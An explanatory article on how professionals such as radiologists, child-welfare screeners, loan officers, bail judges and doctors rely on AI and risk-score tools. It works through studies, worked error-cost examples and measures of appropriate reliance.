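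To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to know which flags were correct. They could ask a panel of specialists to re-read a sample of flagged scans from the first year and from a later one, without seeing the software's result or the original report. If radiologists had learned, they would still reject most of the false flags in the later year, whereas if they had come to over-rely on the software, they would reject a smaller share than in the first year.

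A hospital could also hold back the alert on a random sample of scans until the radiologist had recorded her own opinion. If those first opinions became less accurate over the years, she would probably be relying on the software. Her final reports might not show a loss of skill or attention, because the alert would correct some of her mistakes.

The study provides only weak evidence about whether the radiologist or the software was right. Of 35,896 patients who had a scan with AI, 1,375 had another within 30 days. When the radiologist had rejected a flag on the first scan, she and the software both found no clot in 65% of the repeat scans and both found one in 31%. Those percentages probably come from only about 26 patients, and a clot on the second scan may have formed after the first. When the radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the software hadn't flagged, both found none in 54% of the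 repeat scans. The first diagnosis could still have been right, because the clot may have dissolved between scans.

If radiologists had simply started to accept flags that they used to reject, they would have diagnosed about two more clots per 100 scans. The researchers saw no clear change in the diagnosis rate, but it ranged from 7% to 14% from month to month, which is enough to hide a rise of that size.

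### Rejecting a flag with and without a look

The platform also recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over an alert to look at the key image. The researchers divided 153 radiologists into four groups by how often they did this. The group that looked least, at 8% of alerts, agreed with 81% of flags. Agreement rose to 88% in the next group and 91% in the third, which looked at 26% of alerts. It then fell to 81% in the group that looked most, at 45% of alerts.

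Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group bypassed the alerts while the last group examined them and found reasons to reject some. Lebovitz and her co-authors saw something similar in the three departments they observed. Agreement rates would not distinguish a breast radiologist who dismissed a mark without investigating it from a chest radiologist who rejected one after checking earlier scans.

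The pattern itself is uncertain. Each group had only about 38 radiologists, and moving a cursor does not prove that a radiologist was paying attention. Radiologists may also look more often at flags they already doubt, in which case looking would result from disagreement rather than cause it.

### Catching a wrong score in child welfare

Social workers who screen reports of child abuse can consult the telephone call and the family's records when they disagree with an AI system. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 based on hundreds of items of county data, including earlier welfare cases, criminal records and use of public services. The tool estimates how likely each child is to be the subject of another report or to be removed from home, and the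 worker sees the highest score for any child in the case. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

After the tool went into use, the county discovered a fault. Some database searches had wrongly returned zero, so the tool had calculated some scores as if parts of a family's history did not exist. The county disclosed the fault, which allowed De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, to recalculate the scores workers should have seen and compare them with the scores they saw.

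The workers' decisions changed after the tool arrived, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, a digest of research, links this result to the workers' access to the correct information in the county's own systems. A worker could read in the file about an earlier case that the score had left out.

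The workers did not necessarily notice that a score was faulty. Anyone who gives some weight to the call and the records will follow wrong scores less often than right ones, because wrong scores are more likely to conflict with the other evidence. Decisions about the children improve whether or not the worker notices the fault, but staff may not report faults in the software, because a worker can sensibly set a score aside without suspecting one. Most of the errors were small, so the study is weaker evidence of how workers would cope with a tool that was often badly wrong.

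A worker may also depart from a score that she thinks is accurate. The tool predicts what will happen to a child over the following months, but she has to decide whether the current call warrants an investigation. It may not if, for example, a recent investigation has already answered the question. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore warn against treating departures from the score as a sign of distrust.

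Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed and observed workers who used the Allegheny tool. They found that workers' reliance on the tool depended partly on what they knew about a family that it did not capture, and on how they compared its abilities with their own. The workers also knew that the tool predicted something different from what they were trying to decide. Pressure from the organisation also affected how they used the score, so following it did not always mean they found it convincing.

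### When staff cannot overrule the system

Since 2017, software at a large German bank has decided whether a customer gets a loan and on what terms. The loan officer types in the customer's details, clicks a button and announces the result, without the discretion that the hotline worker and the radiologist have. *‘Let Me Explain’* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) compares this bank with a biotechnology company and a consumer goods company, where staff also had to present AI decisions that they could not easily overrule. Each researcher had studied one of the three organisations for between two and six years.

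When the bank's software rejected an application, it gave the officer a page of bullet points to help explain why, but officers often could not make sense of them. One described a customer with an above-average income and no debts whom the software had rejected for an "unstable financial situation". Officers feared that if they admitted their confusion, customers would see no need for officers. Many therefore did what the researchers call masking. They kept the screen turned away from the customer and made up a more familiar reason, such as a new income threshold or a problem with the customer's credit history.

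The officers' explanations often puzzled customers. The researchers watched an officer tell one man that he had a poor credit history. The man replied that he had no outstanding debts, but the officer insisted there must be an entry he didn't know about. Few customers argued, because they assumed the officer knew best, though some decided to try another bank. Most customers came only once or a few times in several years, so the officers rarely found out that their explanations had failed, and they kept masking.

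Staff who dealt with the same people repeatedly had more chances to adapt. At the biotechnology company, software chose which seeds to use, and seed sorters had to justify its choices to supply chain managers. At first the sorters also hid the software's output and gave vague answers about the colour of the seeds. The managers kept asking questions, and the sorters gradually began to use the software's charts in their conversations.

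Recruiters at the consumer goods company did the reverse of masking. They put the software's personality scores and graphs at the centre of their presentations to managers, who believed that they could judge job candidates themselves and valued the recruiters' opinions less. The recruiters presumably did this because the scores and graphs carried more weight than their own judgement.

Mayer and colleagues attribute these differences to whether clients valued the staff's expertise and whether the two groups met often enough for the staff to learn what clients needed. This explanation fits all three cases, but the researchers developed it from them, and the cases also differ in many other ways. For instance, a decision to reject a loan is far more personal than one about a batch of seeds.

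Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026), which appears to draw on the same research, reports that employees rarely pass on AI outputs unchanged. They reinterpret, reshape and sometimes hide them. A customer at the German bank could therefore be two steps away from the real grounds for a decision, because the bullet points only approximated the software's calculation and the officer then replaced them with something else. Unlike the radiologists, the officers did receive reasons, but they could not connect them with anything they knew about the customer.

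Other lenders let loan officers make the final decision after seeing the software's recommendation, so the officers' own knowledge can still affect the outcome. In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question the AI's advice. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a company that lends to small businesses and found that officers added more profit beyond what the software's recommendations achieved when a decision drew on more "soft" information, which is hard to reduce to numbers.

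## When does following the AI system lead to better decisions?

Following an AI system improves a decision when its output adds information the professional didn't have, and when the mistakes it prevents do more harm than the ones it causes. Agreement rates like those in the study of blood clot alerts can't show whether either condition holds. A hospital also needs to know how often the system is right, how much harm each kind of mistake does, and whether the software and its doctors tend to go wrong on the same patients. It can estimate all of this for lung scans, but a law firm often can't do so for a chatbot's advice, because nobody has the correct answer to compare it with.

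### What a flag and an all-clear are worth

Suppose software reads 1,000 scans, of which 150 show a clot. It flags 88% of these (its sensitivity) and clears 86% of the rest (its specificity). The number of clots is invented, but both percentages come from *Deep learning for pulmonary embolism detection on computed tomography pulmonary angiogram*, which pooled the results of five retrospective studies.

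| | Clot | No clot | Total | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 132 | 119 | 251 | 53% |
| All-clear | 18 | 731 | 749 | 98% |

Only about half of the flags are right, compared with almost all of the all-clears, because most scans show no clot and so even a modest false alarm rate produces many wrong flags. The radiologists in the clot study, who accepted all-clears more readily than flags, may simply have been responding to this difference.

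Newer software does better. *Performance of FDA-Approved AI Algorithms in Detecting Acute Pulmonary Embolism* (DePry, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) pooled six studies of products the FDA has cleared for sale and found 93% sensitivity and 98% specificity. At those rates, nearly nine in ten flags would be right, and a radiologist who still rejected half of them would reject many correct ones.

### Which mistakes cost more

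A flag can be worth acting on even if it is probably wrong. Let p be the probability that a patient has a clot. If the doctor treats the patient, there is a 1 − p chance that she does so needlessly, at a cost C_FP (for "false positive"). If she doesn't, there is a chance p that she leaves a clot untreated, at a cost C_FN ("false negative"). Treatment is the better choice when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

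p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing a clot is 20 times as harmful as needless treatment, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The ratio of 20 is an assumption, but not an unreasonable one. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite death rates of over 30% for untreated clots and under 10% for treated ones, so missing a clot adds at least 20 percentage points to the risk of death. Needless treatment also does harm, because blood thinners can cause serious bleeding. If that harm were equivalent to one extra percentage point in the risk of death, a ratio of 20 would be about right.

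The probability of a clot is 53% after a flag, far above the threshold, and 2.4% after an all-clear, below it. A doctor with no other information should therefore treat every flagged patient, though nearly half of them have no clot, and should not treat the others. If she thought a missed clot was more than about 40 times as harmful as needless treatment, she would need to treat patients even after an all-clear. In practice she can also look at the scan and order more tests, but to dismiss a flag she needs evidence that lowers the probability from 53% to below 5%.

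The formula works for any choice between acting and not acting, but someone has to decide how bad each kind of mistake would be. Doctors broadly agree that a missed clot is worse than a needless prescription. People disagree much more about how to weigh a defendant's needless detention against a crime that detention would have prevented, so two judges could receive the same risk score, trust it equally and still reach different decisions.

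### When a second opinion helps

Now suppose a radiologist reads the same 1,000 scans without seeing the software's results, and her mistakes are unrelated to the software's. She misses 15 of the 150 clots and reports 34 that aren't there. The hospital could combine her readings with the software's results in several ways. The harm totals below count a needless treatment as 1 and a missed clot as 20.

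| Rule | Missed clots | Needless treatments | Total mistakes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the software | 18 | 119 | 137 | 479 |
| Follow the radiologist | 15 | 34 | 49 | 334 |
| Treat only if both see a clot | 31 | 5 | 36 | 625 |
| Treat if either sees a clot | 2 | 148 | 150 | 188 |

Treating only when both the radiologist and the AI system see a clot produces the fewest mistakes but the most harm, because most of those mistakes are missed clots. Treating when either sees one produces the most mistakes but the least harm. Under this rule, the radiologist accepts 127 flags that she would have rejected on her own, and only 13 of them are real clots. That 10% chance of a clot is still above the threshold, so she should treat the patient or order another test.

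The benefit comes entirely from the clots that the software finds and she misses. Suppose instead that the 18 clots the software misses include all 15 that she misses. Treating when either sees a clot would still leave those 15 untreated, and the software would add only false alarms. The cost would rise to 448, compared with 334 if the hospital ignored the software.

The errors that professionals and AI systems make seem to overlap in part. DePry and colleagues describe a study in which one product detected 94% of all clots but 76% of those that radiologists had missed. The clots that were hard for radiologists were therefore also harder for the software, though it still found most of them. Similarly, if a lawyer checks one chatbot's answer with another and both were trained on similar text, both may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right.

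### Two measures of appropriate reliance

A professional who can tell when the system is likely to be wrong can do better than by always following it or always ignoring it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish random errors, which follow no pattern, from systematic ones, such as false alarms on skin folds. When all of a system's errors are random, people get the most correct answers by always following it if it is more accurate than they are, and never following it if it is less accurate. Judging each case separately helps only when some of the errors are systematic.

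Schemmer and colleagues propose two measures of how well people do this. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first judgements that a person corrects after receiving right advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first judgements that she keeps after receiving wrong advice. Both leave out cases in which she and the system agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whose judgement she relied on. For example, a radiologist's first reading might differ from the software's on 100 scans:

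| | Scans | She follows the software | She keeps her own reading | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software right, radiologist wrong | 60 | 40 | 20 | Relative AI reliance: 40/60 = 67% |
| Radiologist right, software wrong | 40 | 10 | 30 | Relative self-reliance: 30/40 = 75% |

She gets 70 scans right, compared with 60 if she had always followed the software and 40 if she had never followed it. Neither AI reliance nor self-reliance means much without the other, because a person who accepts all advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. A person who tosses a coin scores about 50% on each. Anyone who follows right and wrong advice equally often gets two scores that add up to 100%, so a total above 100% is a sign that the person can tell right advice from wrong.

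In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 100 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then saw advice from software and could change their answers. The researchers chose the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. Participants switched to the software's answer in 29.6% of cases where it was right and they had been wrong (relative AI reliance), and kept their own answer in 71.9% of cases where they had been right and the software was wrong (relative self-reliance). The researchers take the second figure as evidence that participants could recognise wrong advice. But participants also kept their first answer about 70% of the time when it was wrong and the advice was right, so they hardly distinguished right advice from wrong. They were crowd workers whose own answers were little better than chance, so their results are weak evidence of how a radiologist would do.

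Some changes improve one measure but worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples accepted right advice more often than people who saw only which features mattered, but they were less likely to keep a right answer than people who saw no explanation.

Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 experiments took this approach, while another ten used a simpler measure, counting every correct final answer as appropriate reliance. A radiologist who was right from the start and agreed with the software would score well on the simpler measure, even though she didn't need the advice. Results from the two groups therefore can't be compared directly.

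### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

Schemmer's measures score each decision by its result, so a sensible decision counts as a failure if it turns out badly. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and the same two opinions, and always picks the opinion with the better expected result.

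Suppose 50 of the 100 disputed scans are sharp and 50 are blurred. The software is right on 45 of the sharp scans but only 15 of the blurred ones, and the radiologist is right on the rest. The ideal decision-maker follows the software on sharp scans and the radiologist on blurred ones, and gets 45 + 35 = 80 right. Always following the software gets 60 right, so choosing when to follow it can add at most 20 correct decisions.

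The radiologist in the table followed the software 50 times, as often as the ideal decision-maker, but got only 70 right because she followed it on the wrong scans. Guo and colleagues call this shortfall discrimination loss, and here it equals half of the possible gain. A colleague who knows about the blurred scans but follows the software 80 times, on all the sharp scans and 30 of the blurred ones, would get 68 right. Her shortfall would be entirely reliance loss, which comes from following the software too often or too rarely.

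The two radiologists need different help. Showing the first that the software fails on blurred scans might help her, but telling her to trust it less would not. The second already knows that it fails on blurred scans and needs to act on that knowledge more often.

Guo and colleagues say that people over-rely on the system only if they follow it more often than the ideal decision-maker would. Even she accepts wrong advice on five sharp scans, because nothing she can see distinguishes them from the other 45. Most studies would call that over-reliance.

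Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments, and separating how often people followed the AI from whether they followed it on the right questions altered some of the conclusions. In one experiment, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had led people to over-rely on it. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI too often, but this lowered their performance only a little, and far less than following it on the wrong questions did. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their opinions, so the experiment could not have shown people and AI doing better together.

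In their main estimates, Guo and colleagues assume that the ideal decision-maker could foresee the outcome of every distinct case, which makes discrimination loss look larger than it is. They report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases to avoid this.

### Missing outcomes and expert opinions

All of these methods depend on the ground truth, which professionals often learn for only a few cases. In the clot study, the few patients who had a second scan within 30 days were probably not typical, since a doctor had a reason to order it. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) points out that a patient who never returns may have recovered because the diagnosis was right, recovered even though it was wrong, or become worse and stayed away.

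A decision can also make it hard to find out whether it was right. A judge who refuses bail never learns what the defendant would have done if released, nor does a bank that rejects a loan learn whether the applicant would have repaid it. A doctor who treats a patient for a clot that was never there may see a clear scan a month later and conclude that the treatment worked.

Developers therefore often use experts' opinions as the ground truth. Lebovitz and colleagues spent 11 months watching radiologists with management duties assess five AI tools at an American hospital. All five had good published results. The bone-age tool, for instance, scored 0.989 on a scale where 1 means the software separates normal from abnormal cases perfectly. But none met expectations when the hospital tried them on its own patients. In one case, the tool for outlining brain tumours included half the scalp.

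The managers began to investigate where the correct answers had come from. For the bone-age tool, they were the average of three radiologists' estimates. The experts who labelled mammograms had looked only at the current image, although the hospital's radiologists considered it malpractice not to check earlier ones. The hospital's own tests had a similar weakness, because they mostly compared the tools with the opinions of one or two of its radiologists. Poor results could mean that a tool was wrong, that the radiologists were wrong or that the two had learned different standards. One manager admitted that she had no idea how good the experts were.

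Experts disagree about clots too. *Interobserver Agreement between On-Call Radiology Resident and General Radiologist Interpretations* found that trainees and staff radiologists gave the same result (clot, no clot or uncertain) for 91% of 694 scans. A hospital that graded flawless software against either group's readings would count some correct outputs as errors.

The problem is worst when the software finds a clot that the radiologist missed, which is when it is most useful. Three of the six studies that DePry and colleagues pooled took the original radiology report as the correct answer. In the worked example, that method would have counted 13 of the software's correct flags as false alarms, because the radiologist had missed those clots.

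The same difficulty affects other professions. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* gives the example of hiring software that learns from past applicants whom someone labelled good or bad candidates. The software's accuracy score measures how well it reproduces those labels, which may not reflect how well people did the job.

The hospital could make reasonable choices without settling who was right. It moved ahead with three of the tools and was undecided about the two for breast cancer. Managers accepted that the tool for sorting chest x-rays would sometimes mark a routine case as urgent, since a radiologist would still read every image. They also wanted the brain tumour tool despite its errors, because they thought their existing way of measuring tumours was very poor. In both cases they weighed the harm mistakes could do against the alternative,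 though they had no reliable error rates to calculate with.

### Patients unlike those in the studies

A low error rate at one hospital may not apply at another. Across the studies that DePry and colleagues pooled, sensitivity ranged from 79.6% to 96.8%, with both figures coming from the same company's product. Among 1,000 patients with 150 clots, the product would miss 31 clots at the lower sensitivity and 5 at the higher. Differences in scanners, patients or the reference diagnoses used to score the product could all have contributed.

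An all-clear is less reliable where clots are more common, even if the software works exactly as before. Suppose the software with 88% sensitivity and 86% specificity moves to a unit where 30% of patients have a clot instead of 15%. It would clear 638 of every 1,000 scans, and 36 of those patients (5.6%) would have a clot. That is above the 4.8% threshold, so a doctor who could safely rely on all-clears in the old unit would be wrong to treat them as sufficient in the new one.

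Hospitals can guard against this by testing software on their own patients, as the managers in Lebovitz's study did. But the test needs reference answers for those patients, and these again may be only a colleague's opinion.

### Advice with no answer key

Calculating relative AI reliance or discrimination loss requires a known correct answer, which some questions don't have. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer. Many professional questions are similar, such as whether a client should settle a dispute or go to trial. A lawyer can check the cases a chatbot cites, but even after the trial she won't know how settling would have turned out.

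Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose asking a different question: how far can the circumstances change before the model changes its recommendation? They borrow the term "warrant" from philosophers' accounts of knowledge and use it for the range of circumstances in which a recommendation has support. To estimate it, they put variations of the question to the model and look for reversals. If someone asks whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students, the tests might go like this:

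| Test | Example | If the choice reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Ask it ten more times | No warrant |
| Reword it | Ask which is worse, or swap the order | No warrant |
| Narrow it | Ask about engineering students | Conditional warrant |
| Broaden or shift it | Ask about high-school students | Basic warrant |

The first test a recommendation fails determines its category, and a recommendation that passes every test receives strong warrant. A reversal for high-school students gives the user reason not to extend the advice beyond college students, but it doesn't count against the advice for college students.

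Vardi and Sedoc ran the tests on seven models, using 100 everyday and professional questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's recommendations received no warrant on 25 questions, and a small Llama model's received none on 81. Models reported high confidence in some of these recommendations. For example, two reported 100% confidence in their answers on whether a musician should prefer to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but both models' answers changed when the question was repeated or reworded.

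To check that the categories were meaningful, the researchers also used 40 questions that experts had sorted in advance. For all six models tested, the average rating rose or stayed the same from each of the experts' categories to the next, though the exact category matched for only 30% to 60% of questions. On the original 100 questions, members of the public tended to agree with one another more when a model's recommendation had stronger warrant. This link was moderate for six of the seven models and weak for the other.

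These results suggest that the tests detect something real, but public agreement doesn't show that an answer is correct. A model that has learned a common misconception could repeat it under every wording and receive strong warrant, and the public might agree because they share it. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could pass every test on every question. They also note that an automated set of questions may leave out the circumstance that matters, which makes a recommendation look better supported than it is.

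The reversals may be more useful to a professional than the category. If the chatbot recommends a trial but switches to a settlement when told that the client can't wait a year for the money, the lawyer knows to ask whether her client can wait that long. A recommendation that changes with the order of the options gives her no reason to prefer either option. Failing the tests is therefore more informative than passing them. Vardi and Sedoc advise against treating the result as a rule for when to act. A result that is good enough for a low-stakes, reversible decision may not be for one where the client could lose her home.

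The study did not test whether seeing these results helps people make better decisions. Researchers could test this only on decisions whose quality they can check independently, which are the decisions where professionals least need such a method.

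## Do professionals rely on AI systems too much or too little?

Professionals rely on AI systems both too much and too little, and one person can do both on the same case. Radiologists have given too little weight to an AI system's output, and most of the bail judges in one large American city made worse decisions when they overrode a risk score. In other experiments, doctors followed advice that researchers had deliberately made wrong. The results differ partly because the experiments were designed differently. Researchers who plant wrong advice are looking for over-reliance, whereas a system that is more accurate than the participants gives them many chances to reject good advice.

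### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 227 radiologists, most of them recruited through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists read chest x-rays of past patients and estimated the probability of each abnormality. They saw the x-rays alone, with the patient's clinical history, with the AI's probabilities, or with both. The researchers measured accuracy by how close the radiologists' answers came to the average opinion of five chest specialists.

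The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them could have improved by copying it. Seeing its output shrank the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but did not improve their average accuracy. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not use, reduced their average error by 4%.

The AI's output helped in some cases and did harm in others, and the effects roughly cancelled out. It helped when the AI predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and when the radiologist had been unsure. It did harm when the AI's prediction was uncertain, or when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was there. A radiologist who used the output perfectly could not have been harmed by it, since she could always have ignored it. The radiologists must therefore have been combining the AI's predictions with their own judgements badly.

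Agarwal and colleagues identify two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight compared with their own reading, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the output as independent evidence, although they and the AI had looked at the same x-ray. The researchers' model of how a radiologist combines the evidence can be written as:

log(final odds) = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × log(odds from her own reading)

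An ideal reader would have b = 1 and d = 1, and would count only the evidence the AI adds to what she has already seen. A radiologist whose b is smaller than her d underweights the AI.

Suppose that, from her own reading, she estimates a 20% probability of an abnormality, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI then gives a high score that is 16 times as common in patients with the abnormality as in those without it. If the score were entirely new evidence, she should multiply her odds by 16, which gives 4 to 1, or 80%. If she gives the AI half weight (b = 0.5), she multiplies her odds by only 4, the square root of 16, and reports 50%, which is too low because she has under-relied on the AI.

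But suppose a white patch raised the AI's score, and she had already taken it into account. The score then adds little, and perhaps she should only double her odds, to 1 to 2, or 33%. Her answer of 50% is now too high, even though she gave the AI only half weight. Telling her to trust the AI more would make her error worse, because at full weight she would report 80%.

The numbers in this example are invented, but a model that included both errors fitted the radiologists' answers best. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, a hospital should give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and rarely to a radiologist who can see the AI's output. The experiment used one academic system and two broad categories of abnormality, so the best division of work could differ for other tools.

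### Judges who overrode a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Under the law there, judges are to release most defendants before trial and consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. For each defendant, the judge received two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. The scores came from a simple points system whose factors the judges could see, not from an opaque AI system. The study therefore shows how well professionals overrule a prediction when they can find out how it was made.

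The judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release. To evaluate these overrides, the researchers compared each judge with the score at the same release rate, because a lenient judge releases riskier people and comparing raw outcomes would be misleading. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the court had released the 80 with the lowest scores. The judge had detained some of those 80, so their outcomes were unknown. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly all defendants with low scores, so the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from those judges' cases.

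On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the score, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides no better than random.

The better and worse judges overrode the score about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court that monitored only override rates could not tell them apart. They had similar years of experience but seem to have used information outside the score differently. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted to dramatic cases. After a hearing about someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more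 low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in outcomes.

These conclusions assume that the judges were trying to do what the law required. A judge might release a high-risk defendant for a humane reason that the misconduct rate doesn't capture. But the researchers found similar results when they counted only violent crime or looked at different groups of defendants, so such reasons are less likely to explain the whole difference.

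The hotline workers in Allegheny County did better when they departed from wrong scores, perhaps because they had a phone call and a family's records to compare with the score. The bail judges generally decided from a short report before the hearing, and the hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, so they had much less information with which to correct the score.

### Doctors who followed wrong advice

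Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen these ratings themselves, making the first ten correct and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. When the supplied rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 45%.

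Language models can also mislead doctors who know that the models make mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received suggestions to which the researchers had added clinically significant errors. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

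Neither experiment compared wrong advice with no advice. The doctors who saw errors also did not get the correct suggestions that helped the other group, so the difference between the groups overstates the harm the errors did.

*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Shaw and Nave gave members of the public logic puzzles that tempt people into a wrong first answer. People without a chatbot solved about 46% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71% when its answer was right and 31% when it was wrong, so bad advice left them worse off than no advice. The researchers call uncritical acceptance of the chatbot's answers "cognitive surrender". Doctors know far more about diagnosis than the public knows about trick puzzles, so the effect may not be the same size for them.

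The newest of these trials on doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a way to reduce the harm. The researchers gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and inserted serious errors into the advice for three cases. Half of the doctors saw only the advice. The others also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been in benchmark tests, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each piece of advice, based on the average of ratings from three other language models. The doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

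Unlike a general warning about AI, the traffic light shows a doctor which answer to doubt. But the trial tested both cues together, so it's unclear which one helped. Other models may also be better at detecting errors that a researcher has inserted than mistakes they would have made themselves.

Wrong advice was far more common in these experiments than a hospital would accept from a tool it uses every day. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong. At that error rate, the most experienced radiologists would rate about 71% of the images in the set correctly. If only 5% of the suggestions were wrong and the radiologists responded in the same way, they would rate about 80% correctly. But they might respond differently, because people who rarely see errors have less reason to look for them.

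### People and AI together, compared with either alone

A hospital deciding whether to combine its doctors with an AI system needs to know how well each would do alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was small, at 0.23 standard deviations.

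People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse. The losses were mostly in tasks that involved choosing between options, such as classifying an image. Creative tasks, such as writing, tended to show gains, but there were few such experiments and the average gain could have been due to chance.

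The pooled experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, before most doctors had used a capable language model. Raees and Papangelis found that research on reliance still depends heavily on novices, but two later trials with doctors show a similar pattern.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to an ordinary chatbot did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the chatbot alone scored much higher than they did. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases to test a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a colleague. The model analysed each case, compared its conclusions with the doctor's, listed where they agreed and disagreed, and commented on each diagnosis.

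The 70 American doctors in this second trial scored 75% with conventional resources such as medical reference sites. They scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and 82% when they saw it afterwards. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of doctors who used it. The redesigned tool seems to have helped doctors use the AI's analysis, but they did not measurably improve on it. These doctors were also more familiar with AI (8% had never used a generative model, compared with 32% in the first trial), which may account for some of the improvement.

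### Overriding a system that is usually right

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, far outscored doctors. The system uses language models to simulate a panel of clinical experts. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), it first decides what to ask about the patient, then orders tests and revises its working diagnosis as the results arrive. In the study's test, which *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* introduced, the doctor or AI starts each case with a short summary and must ask a separate model for each further finding.

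An AI diagnostic tool correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report. Doctors correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and internet searches and 22% without them. On a separate set of emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and doctors 47%.

With a gap this large, a doctor who disagrees with the AI is usually wrong. The table shows what would happen in 100 cases of each kind if the doctor's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's.

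| | Hard published cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 30 | 38 |
| Only the AI right | 53 | 42 |
| Only the doctor right | 6 | 9 |
| Neither right | 11 | 11 |

If a doctor kept her own diagnosis whenever she and the AI disagreed, then in every 100 hard cases she would be right in 6 where the AI was wrong, and wrong in 53 where the AI was right. To justify overriding the AI, she would need further evidence that is about nine times as likely if she is right as if the AI is right, or about five times as likely in the emergency cases. These figures assume that her mistakes and the AI's are unrelated. Dropping that assumption would change the figures but not reverse the conclusion, because the AI was wrong in only 17 of every 100 hard cases. Even if the doctor were right in all 17, she would be wrong in 64 others where the AI was right.

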